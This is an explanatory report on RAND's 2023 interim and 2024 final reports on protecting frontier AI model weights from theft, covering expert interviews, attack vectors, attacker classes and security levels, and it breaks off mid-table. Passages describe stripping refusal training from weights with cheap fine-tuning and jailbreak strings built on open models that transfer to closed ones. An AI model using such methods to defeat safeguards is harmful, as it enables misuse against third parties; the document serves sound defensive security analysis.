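# RAND's 2023 interim report on securing AI model weights and how it became the 2024 final report

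## The 2023 report and its case for protecting model weights

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation, published *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights: Interim Report*, a working paper on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their most capable models. The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, followed in May 2024. Both reports concern the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time of their development.

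Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has and how they connect. Anyone who holds the weights, knows the architecture and has enough computing power can run the model.

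The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file. Jason Clinton is chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In VentureBeat's December 2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he said his company's file was about a terabyte and estimated that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect it.

### What a thief gains

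Ordinary customers never have access to that file. They send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, so the developer can log what they ask, filter the answers and close an account. The developer can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's machines. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that when a developer publishes weights on purpose, use and misuse are likewise harder to monitor than with a model that people can reach only through an API or a website.

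Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy of the weights keeps that training, but it is easy to undo. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Researchers rented a single graphics processor for about $200 and briefly trained the model further with low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The altered model stopped refusing and would explain how to poison food. Metta and colleagues doubt that better safety training would fix this. A thief keeps the file permanently, so a safeguard would have to withstand every removal method anyone later invents.

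A theft is also hard to contain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a scenario in which the thief removes the safeguards and redistributes the unrestricted version at scale. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the US government would have few options after such a theft, since nobody can recall the weights. They concluded that preparation for this kind of emergency has to be mostly prevention.

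The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND (2024) knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, that had irreversibly released a leading model of the time. The first was of Meta's original Llama, in March 2023. The second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The case for protecting weights therefore rests on what a theft would make possible and on a couple of leaks, and hardly at all on known thefts.

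### From the interim report to the final one

In 2023, after the Llama leak, the security of model weights became a matter of public policy. In July, Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called the security of frontier models a critical priority. In September, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the precautions it must take to the dangers of the model it is building. Metta and colleagues explain that the policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons. Before training such a model, Anthropic must have security good enough that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights and states could steal them only at significant expense.

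On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the models' weights and what physical and digital measures protected them.

A reporting requirement doesn't establish how to judge what companies report. RAND said it undertook its work because companies, officials and outsiders needed a shared understanding of how a company's security measures translate into actual security.

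Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny wrote the interim report, numbered WR-A2849-1. RAND's citation dates it only to 2023. It probably came out late that year, though the exact day is not established. Metta and colleagues consulted it online on 15 December 2023, and VentureBeat called it new in an article that also treated the October order as recent.

RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* announced the final report, RR-A2849-1, on 30 May 2024. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley joined as authors. Matheny is no longer listed as an author, but RAND thanks him among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Of the six authors, only Lahav, of Pattern Labs, worked outside RAND. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND peer-reviewed the report, and gifts from RAND's supporters funded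 the work. A revision in June 2024 added acknowledgments, corrected the formatting and made one addition to Appendix A, which contains the full list of attacks.

The following account of the interim report's content comes entirely from three publications that quote or summarise it: the VentureBeat article of December 2023, Metta and colleagues' paper of May 2024 and Wasil and colleagues' paper of July 2024. The interim report may have included points that none of them mentions. Metta and colleagues treat it as a working version of a fuller, forthcoming report, and mention interviews with more than thirty experts, about forty attack vectors (distinct ways of reaching the weights) and five security levels.

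### Why weights and not something else

The 2023 interim report called for AI laboratories to give model weights special attention in their security plans. In a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote from its third page, it argued that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites" for training an advanced model, including computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements. Anyone who copies the weights gets the product of all that work and may be able to use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

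The quotation limits the saving to "some (though not all) cases", but VentureBeat's paraphrase omits this limit. Neither publication gives a reason for the limit.

In the final report, RAND makes the case in two parts, risk assessment and feasibility. The first closely follows the 2023 argument and even keeps the sentence about costly prerequisites, with "result" changed to "culmination". But RAND has dropped the hedge and now holds that abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible" for someone who has the weights. It names only two other things the thief would need: computing power to run the model, and the architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

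The final report also quantifies the saving. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). GPT-4's training data is rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Running a model costs an estimated $0.005 or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

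RAND converts that last figure to roughly $0.0065 per word, but it must have meant per thousand words. By RAND's own rule of thumb, three words make about four tokens, so a thousand words cost around two-thirds of a cent. At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as GPT-4's reported training cost. Someone without an efficient data centre would pay more per token, but the gap is so wide that the extra cost hardly matters to the argument.

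The feasibility part concerns which secrets a company can realistically keep. A model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run faster. Training data often come from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the company never had exclusive control of them.

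Weights are different on both counts. People use them all the time, but most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model without copying the weights. The file is also large. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, which gives a watchful defender some time to notice. RAND also assumes that customers expect these models to be available online at all hours, so a company that sells access cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights.

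A thief needs both the weights and the architecture to use a model, so a defender only has to protect one of them. RAND's advice amounts to protecting the weights, because they are easier to guard.

The training costs were new in 2024, at least in the form RAND gives them, because they come from Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The count of "arguably two" leaks was also new, since the Mistral leak dates from January 2024. The feasibility argument, the price of running a model and the terabyte figure may have been added in 2024 or may have been in the interim report from the start. None of the three publications attributes them to the interim report, but RAND's source for the size of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and nothing in the reasoning depends on later events.

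The same uncertainty applies to the final report's exclusions. The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and only for large language models and similar models that also handle images or other media. It excludes the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code, as well as the misuse of a model through its legitimate API, plans for limiting the damage after a theft, and anything governments or the wider research community might do.

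The report also omits integrity, the protection of weights against tampering. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an attacker who alters or "poisons" the weights can make a model's output wrong or even dangerous without stealing them.

### The objection from open models

Some developers publish their weights, and several defenders of this practice told VentureBeat that the worry about theft was overdone. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" to worry about leaks because capable weights were already free to download and the open-source community was catching up quickly. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that openness usually makes software safer because anyone can inspect it.

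In a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others argued for focusing on the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models or older technology already pose. They described the evidence for this risk as "quite limited". They also listed less market concentration, faster innovation and more transparency as benefits of open models. NTIA later credited open weights with similar benefits, and added that they let people use a model without handing their data to a third party.

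Patry's argument works well for ordinary software, where flaws usually harm the people who run the program. With model weights, the likely victims are third parties, such as the targets of a deepfake scam, as Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in the same article. Falcon's argument depends on open models keeping up with closed ones, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still put closed models ahead on average. Nevo was not worried about the models of 2023, and Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the risks that concerned him most. But Nevo thought it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years.

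RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, and its final report excludes any model whose weights are not critical to protect. It holds that the decision to release a future model should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. RAND concedes that assessing such risks is a young field, and allows that a company might apply the protections by default to a model nobody has assessed yet.

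The two sides differ mainly over that default, because the Stanford researchers want evidence of added risk first. Their demand seems much more justified for a law that restricts publication, which would significantly harm outside researchers and users, than for a company securing a file it never meant to publish.

Metta and colleagues also address a more practical objection, that criminals have little reason to steal a model they can trick into misbehaving through its normal interface. They cite an experiment in which researchers used two open models to develop strings of text that defeat a model's refusals. The strings also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. This shows that access to some weights helps an attacker against other models, but it is stronger evidence of the danger of open release than of theft. A better answer is that the developer can notice and block such tricks when they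 run on its own servers, but not when they run on a stolen copy.

### Algorithmic insights

RAND has since addressed one of the exclusions in a separate project. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 July 2026, extends the framework for model weights to the techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. Two of its six authors, Nevo and Bradley, also co-wrote the 2024 report.

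The same difficulty led RAND to pass over architecture in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such insights, unlike weights, generally do not exist as a single digital object. They are scattered through source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Defenders can watch for the copying of a large file, which takes hours, but have no comparable signal when an idea leaks.

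## The interviews and written sources behind the reports

Metta and colleagues wrote that the full report would draw on more than thirty experts, including national security specialists in cybersecurity and top security executives at AI companies. The report had not yet been published, so their figure doesn't show how many interviews RAND had held by the end of 2023.

In a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead author said his team had worked on the report for more than a year. The final report came out at the end of May 2024, so the work must have begun by the spring of 2023, and the team could have finished most of the interviews by December. The team was already citing real attacks by then, since VentureBeat quotes the interim report on "empirical evidence" that attackers actively use the methods it lists.

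### The 32 experts

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people for the final report. It calls the interviews a primary source, particularly for its recommendations and its benchmarks, which are sets of concrete measures that roughly achieve each level of protection.

| Group | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Prominent information security experts from industry | 6 |
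| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Experts on insider threats, such as employees who steal from their employer | 2 |

RAND needed people like these because the most capable attackers are the ones with the least public information about them. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. AI developers can't fill this gap themselves because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the national security experts came from several countries and that the people he consulted included professional attackers and defenders.

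Eighteen of the 32 interviewees had worked at a frontier AI company, and 14 of them still did. Such people know where copies of the weights are, who uses them and which precautions would stop research. Outsiders would struggle to learn this without interviewing them, and RAND accepts that companies have good reasons to keep much of it private.

The same people had a stake in the result. RAND intended the report as a shared standard, so company staff were helping to decide how their own employers would be measured. An executive might play down a threat that would be expensive to stop, while a security chief might play up one that justifies a bigger budget. Few people knew the problem better or had more reason to think it important than Jason Clinton of Anthropic, one of the experts RAND thanks. Because these interests conflict, it's hard to say whether they made the report too demanding or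 too lenient.

The ten interviewees who were not security or insider-threat specialists all worked, or had worked, at a frontier AI company. RAND's groups therefore leave out, for example, academic AI researchers who never worked at one. This probably has little effect on judgments about whether an attack would work, but more on judgments about whether a precaution is worth the burden it places on researchers.

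At least one author also had a commercial interest. Irregular, an AI security company formerly called Pattern Labs, identifies co-author Dan Lahav as its chief executive on *Securing AI Model Weights*, its web page about the report.

RAND thanks 18 experts by name and others who preferred to stay anonymous. Besides Clinton, the named experts include Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director; Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House; Phil Venables, then security chief at Google Cloud; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. RAND doesn't match the names to the groups. The list is good evidence that the authors had access to senior people, but not that those people endorsed the work. RAND says that not all of the experts support every recommendation and conclusion, and that their views don't necessarily represent their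 institutions, including the US government.

### The questions

RAND published its interview questions in an appendix and describes them as informal. Interviewers varied the wording, followed up on answers and skipped questions outside an expert's field.

The interviewers began by describing the report's goals and asking for comments on its scope. They then asked which attacks AI companies should prepare for, which of these were specific to model weights and which ones companies underestimated. They also asked for public examples of these attacks being used, especially the advanced or controversial ones. Other questions covered protective measures, including those relevant only against more capable attackers. The interviewers also asked experts what they would most advocate for after weighing the security benefits against drawbacks such as lost productivity.

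These questions mostly encouraged experts to add things. Interviewers asked about underestimated attacks but had no question about exaggerated ones. The closest they came was asking for thoughts on controversial suggestions from earlier interviews. RAND partly corrected for this in the follow-ups, when it sent experts its draft lists and invited them to contest attacks, change scores and remove protective measures.

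The interviewers also asked who else they should talk to. In a small and secretive field, this may be the only practical way to find the right people, but experts may recommend colleagues who share their views. RAND doesn't report how many of the 32 it found through recommendations.

### The written sources

By Nevo's count, the report cites several hundred sources, including academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and news stories. RAND used them mainly to support its statements, put claims in context and get ideas for organising the material. RAND also drew many of the attacks and protective measures from this literature, alongside those the experts suggested.

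The main models for the list of attacks were two catalogues from MITRE, an American nonprofit. ATT&CK describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against computer systems in general, and ATLAS does the same for AI systems. RAND says that both influenced its list, but it did not adopt their structure because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry terminology they didn't need. That suits a report meant for policymakers, but a security team whose defences already follow ATT&CK has to translate RAND's list into ATT&CK's terms.

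RAND similarly sorted its protective measures into categories specific to AI, such as the storage of weights and the interfaces through which staff may use them. It did so even though many of the interviewees had been influenced by the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing an organisation's cybersecurity risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Here RAND matched the two systems itself, marking each category in an appendix with the corresponding NIST code.

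RAND also drew on three works about the weaknesses of machine learning: a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks, a risk framework from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. Such works cover a wider subject than RAND's reports, including the poisoning of training data, which RAND left out because it is less likely to help anyone steal weights.

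Published sources gave RAND mostly indirect evidence about the most capable states. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. These figures show that a state can afford very ambitious operations, but they are little help in estimating the odds of success against a particular AI company.

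### From opinions to scores

RAND asked the experts to score those odds for each combination of its 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacking operation, for a total of 190 scores. The classes, which RAND calls operational capacity categories, range from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Scores run from 1, for a chance of success of up to 20%, to 5, for a chance above 80%. Each score is an expert's estimate for a single hypothetical operation against an average technology company with only the most widely available protections. It combines judgements about whether the company has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Two experts who agree that a state could bribe an engineer might still give different scores if one doubts that the state would take the risk.

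The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then drew up tentative scores, showed them to experts in later rounds and asked for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where experts could discuss the scores face to face.

The published scores are rough, rounded averages. RAND could not calculate them directly because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. It describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, so the scores also reflect RAND's own judgement.

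RAND admits that most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. This was sensible up to a point, since an expert on bribery may know nothing about graphics processors. RAND also encouraged experts to concentrate on scores they considered wrong, which is an efficient way to find mistakes. But if nobody objected to a score, the experts may have agreed with it, or no one with the right knowledge may have looked at it. RAND doesn't publish how many opinions went into each score. Showing experts a tentative score may also have drawn their own estimates towards it, and in a workshop a confident speaker can persuade others without having better evidence.

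RAND disregarded an opinion if existing evidence directly contradicted it. Its example is a claim that an attack is infeasible for a class of attackers that has already carried it out several times. The rule is reasonable, but it could raise scores much more easily than lower them. A few known cases are enough to refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but because failed attempts seldom come to light, hardly any public evidence could refute a claim that a secretive state can carry one out.

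RAND worries more that its scores underestimate the threat. The most capable attackers often go undetected for years, so a count of known attacks would miss many of theirs. RAND also warns against judging feasibility by price, such as the price of a way into the Chrome browser, because a state that has already built such tools can reuse them at very little cost. These are strong arguments against relying only on public cases or prices, but weaker arguments that the scores are too low, since RAND had consulted people who knew about secret attacks and could allow for them.

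### Disagreement among the experts

An average is most informative when opinions are close together. RAND found relatively little disagreement among experts about ordinary digital attacks, such as password theft. Experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3, the level of organised cybercrime and insiders, than about states. Opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and recruiting employees as spies. Experts also differed a great deal over side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power consumption, and over attackers with a large supply of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Most agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

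Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts disagreed widely about defending against states. Some thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought known attacks clearly refuted the first view. He thought the second was slightly overstated, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

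Averaging hides this kind of split. If half the experts choose 1 and the other half choose 5, the average is 3, a score none of them chose. RAND discusses the most disputed subjects in its text, but its table gives only one number for each combination of attack and attacker. The scores for amateurs and criminals are therefore considerably more trustworthy than those for states.

RAND's later project on algorithmic insights used a more structured procedure, though with fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited twenty experts for a workshop in May 2025, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, and held eight 45-minute follow-up interviews. Participants filled in worksheets before the workshop, so the researchers had their opinions before group discussion could influence them. Each expert rated an attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers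 to a five-point scale. A middling score therefore points to a divided panel, whereas in the 2024 report it could also mean that everyone thought the odds were about even. In analysing the discussions, the researchers also noted where a participant's background or motivation seemed to drive the importance they gave to an issue, a check that RAND does not describe in the 2024 report.

The later study also found that opinions on physical security depended on people's careers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced measures, such as rooms shielded against leaking signals, were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. If the 2024 interviewees were divided in the same way, the scores for physical attacks depended partly on how many people RAND interviewed from each profession. Only six of the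 32 came from government, so the intelligence view may well have been in the minority. RAND didn't publish the 2024 opinions by group, so readers can't check this.

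## The list of attacks, from about forty to 38

According to Metta and colleagues, the interim report described approximately forty attack vectors. VentureBeat also gave the number as 40 and quoted the report's description of them as "meaningfully distinct". Together, the two publications name five kinds of attack: abusing existing credentials such as passwords, compromising the access control system, getting physical access to sensitive machines, going through suppliers, and placing people inside the organisation. Co-author Dan Lahav told VentureBeat that some of the methods were classics of information security, while others could be unique to stealing AI weights.

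The final report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. All five kinds of attack from the 2023 accounts are among the nine, mostly under very similar names, so RAND had probably settled much of the grouping by the end of 2023. The other four categories may also have existed by then, since neither 2023 account was meant to give a full list.

No source explains why about forty became 38, and the change may mean very little. The final report itself says "approximately 38" vectors, and the count depends on how attacks are grouped. For example, RAND treats finding a single zero-day and having a large supply of them as two vectors, because an attacker with fifty can get through layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two. But it illustrates both deliberate backdoors and attacks through suppliers with the same case, the secret ownership of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG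 by the CIA and German intelligence, and merging those two vectors would bring the count to 37.

### The nine categories

To count as a vector, a method must directly help an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or copy them out. It need not accomplish the whole theft or involve a computer. The cases in this table come from the appendix where RAND documents each vector.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | A documented case |
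|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to make a machine obey | Spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Obtains a real user's password or key | The 2022 breach of Uber, through targeted deceptive messages |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Breaks or forges the checks that keep outsiders out | Forged certificates from DigiNotar, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians in 2011 |
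| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a neglected copy or a badly configured way in | Access to the bank details of 80,000 Capital One users in 2019, through a misconfigured firewall |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or reconstructs a model from its answers | A malicious component in a test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which extracted data from infected systems |
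| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, or eavesdrops on machines and people | 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach networks cut off from the internet |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines in person, by stealth or force | Attackers posing as night cleaners who planted keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through a supplier's product, code or access | The compromise of software updates from SolarWinds |
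| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens, persuades or plants people | Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

The SolarWinds attack shows why a company can't protect itself just by securing its own systems. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers, whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got backdoors into 18,000 organisations that had downloaded SolarWinds updates. They then chose more than 200 of these, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for closer attention, and had about 14 months of undetected access. They also forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which belongs under a different heading in RAND's list. Real operations often combine vectors, and RAND says it divided the vectors into categories mainly for readability.

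The human category includes more than bribery. Montes's recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND points out that recruiters can also lie about who they are and what they want, so they can tailor their story to each employee's convictions. Loyalty is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help a foreign state while believing that they are helping to slow AI progress.

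The main lesson of the nine categories for defenders is that strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. RAND holds that, in most cases, being vulnerable to a single attack vector is enough to compromise an organisation's security.

### How good is the evidence?

According to VentureBeat, the interim report stressed that its attack vectors were not theoretical and claimed empirical evidence that they were "actively executed (and, in some cases, even widely deployed)". Read literally, this covers all of the roughly forty vectors. The final report makes the slightly weaker claim that attackers have used "the vast majority" of its 38 vectors in real environments.

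RAND included a vector suggested for the final list if it found public evidence of a successful real attack on a digital system that used it. A vector could also qualify if most of the experts who commented on it judged it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but the evidence was not public. RAND says that several of the AI-specific vectors qualified because experts judged them likely, and that a small number of advanced state techniques qualified on expert testimony. For the few vectors without direct evidence, it offers similar or analogous cases.

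By this rule, the 2023 claim was too strong if it meant every vector on a list like the final one, because experts can consider an attack nascent but likely before anyone has carried it out. None of the publications that describe the interim report gives its rule for including vectors, so RAND may have changed the list or just worded the claim more carefully in 2024.

The appendix to the final report gives plenty of evidence for common attacks. RAND cites a database showing that attackers had exploited at least 186 of the software vulnerabilities discovered in 2022, and it lists many named breaches that began with a stolen or guessed password. The evidence is much thinner for some of the rarer methods. RAND admits that real examples of AI-specific attacks are still scarce. For model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, it cites a Microsoft testing tool,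 an old mobile-phone algorithm, and researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models. Experts' assessments of this attack ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

A few of the other examples don't closely match the attacks they illustrate. RAND describes techniques for breaking into specially hardened hardware but names no incident. Its example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data facility, where the attackers took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. Its example of access approved by an organisation's leaders is Carnivore, an FBI wiretapping tool that the courts authorised. These cases show that such attacks are physically possible, but not that a thief has used them to steal a company's secrets.

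The "vast majority" is partly a product of RAND's method, since researchers who look for attacks with successful real cases will mostly list attacks that have them. The cases are still a good answer to anyone who thinks the methods are fantasy, and RAND found that even some senior security experts presumed certain state techniques to be infeasible. But the cases don't establish how often the methods succeed. They also didn't involve the theft of frontier model weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such a theft. The interim report's claim of empirical evidence was therefore sound for most of the methods, but it wasn't evidence that thieves were already using them on weights.

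### Five classes of attacking operation

Most attackers may be unable to carry out an attack even if it is well documented, so RAND defines five operational capacities, each by the rough upper limit of the resources available to an operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Prior resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
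| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
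| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A capable gang that attacks at random counts as OC2, even if its best operations would be OC3. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most. How highly a state prioritizes a company therefore matters as much as the state's general ability. Each class also includes the capacities of the classes below it.

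OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and hacking skill but may already have access to the weights. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the necessary measures only partly overlap. The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND kept all five classes for its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, in which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors.

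### Reading the feasibility table

The final report's feasibility table has one row for each attack vector and one column for each class of attacker, with scores that RAND drew from its experts. Each step on the five-point scale covers 20 percentage points, so a 3 means a 40–60% chance of success. An attack counts as a success if it directly advances the theft, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish it. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. Because the classes are so mixed, RAND scores each one by the member most capable of the attack in question.

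RAND's "bribes and cooperation" category, for example, covers bribery and persuading people without money. Its scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. RAND estimates that an amateur with $1,000 (OC1) or a lone professional with $10,000 (OC2) has at most a 20% chance of getting useful help from an employee. The chance is 60–80% for OC3 and OC4, and above 80% for OC5.

The score probably jumps at OC3 because a million dollars is a far more tempting bribe and because OC3 includes insiders, some of whom need little persuading. Since the score reflects the class's most capable member, the 4 may describe a resentful employee better than a criminal gang. OC4 also scores 4, but a state could be almost 20 percentage points more likely to succeed and still get the same score.

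Experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show why. If a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% confident that each of them won't leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, assuming their decisions are independent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in 50 people.

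Each score is for one operation, so the danger grows with the number of attempts. At the top of the lowest band, where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same company are seldom independent, because a failed one may put the defenders on alert. Still, a score of 1 is little reassurance when there are many attackers of that kind.

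### What the scores add to the list

The table lets a defender decide which attackers to stop and then see which vectors those attackers could use. A bare list doesn't show that fewer attackers can seize a data centre by military force than can send a deceptive email. RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible, which makes 10 of the 38 vectors open to OC1, 15 to OC2, 29 to OC3, 37 to OC4 and all 38 to OC5. The largest increase, 14 vectors, comes at OC3, which covers organised crime and insiders and is below the level of state attackers.

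The top two classes, OC4 (ordinary state operations) and OC5 (top-priority state operations), differ mainly in how likely their attacks are to succeed. OC5 adds only one vector to OC4's range, military takeover, but 20 vectors score 5 for OC5, compared with 9 for OC4. This comparison depends on the scores for states, which the experts disagreed about most.

RAND highlights the vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, because a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against them. It counts eight in its text and "about a dozen" in its overview, but the table has nine: intentional backdoors, model extraction, side-channel attacks, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardened hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, placing a spy as a job candidate, and gaining leverage over the organisation itself. Leaving out military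 takeover, which is feasible only for OC5, would give eight. The table is the better source for anyone using the list as a checklist.

The table can't show the odds of a complete theft from a particular AI company, because its hypothetical target has only basic protections and it scores each vector separately, without measuring an attacker's skill at combining them. RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign power working in secret. It warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

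The scores also date from 2024. RAND marks seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking. It doesn't mark zero-day exploits, although Jason Clinton of Anthropic had told VentureBeat in 2023 that he worried attackers would soon find software vulnerabilities far more easily. He expected companies to switch from scheduled patch days to daily patching within a year or two. If he was right, RAND should have marked zero-day exploits too.

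The publications that describe the interim report mention neither scores nor operational capacities, so it is not known whether the report had an equivalent table. However, Metta and colleagues quote its definition of the highest security level, which concerns the "attack vectors available to" most high-priority attacks by the most capable states. RAND must therefore have had some view in 2023 of which attackers could use which methods, whether or not it had put numbers on it.

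## The five security levels and the recommendations in 2023 and 2024

RAND's security levels pair each class of attacker with the protection a company would need against it. They help a company work out what to build, which it can't do from a table of attack scores alone.

The interim report already had five security levels. Metta and colleagues focus on the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), and list what a company at that level does. It allows access to the weights only from inside a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room where US officials handle secret intelligence. It stores the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world, and strictly vets every piece of hardware that handles them. It also regularly uses red teams, who play attackers and try to reach the weights and copy them out.

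According to Metta and colleagues, the interim report stressed that every laboratory advancing the frontier of AI should aim for SL5. It said that reaching that level would almost certainly take extensive collaboration with national security agencies.

### The definitions

The final report defines all five security levels. RAND matches them one to one with its classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5. The table also shows two of the requirements that increase at higher levels. An independent security layer is a defence that should hold even if an attacker has completely broken all the others.

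| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Independent layers | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | No number set | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists, including capable groups making a low-priority attempt | No number set | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |
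| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 4 | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 8 | At least as for SL4 |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 each as a system that "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers. The 2023 definition of SL5, as Metta and colleagues quote it, used the same words, but the 2024 definition does not.

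| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
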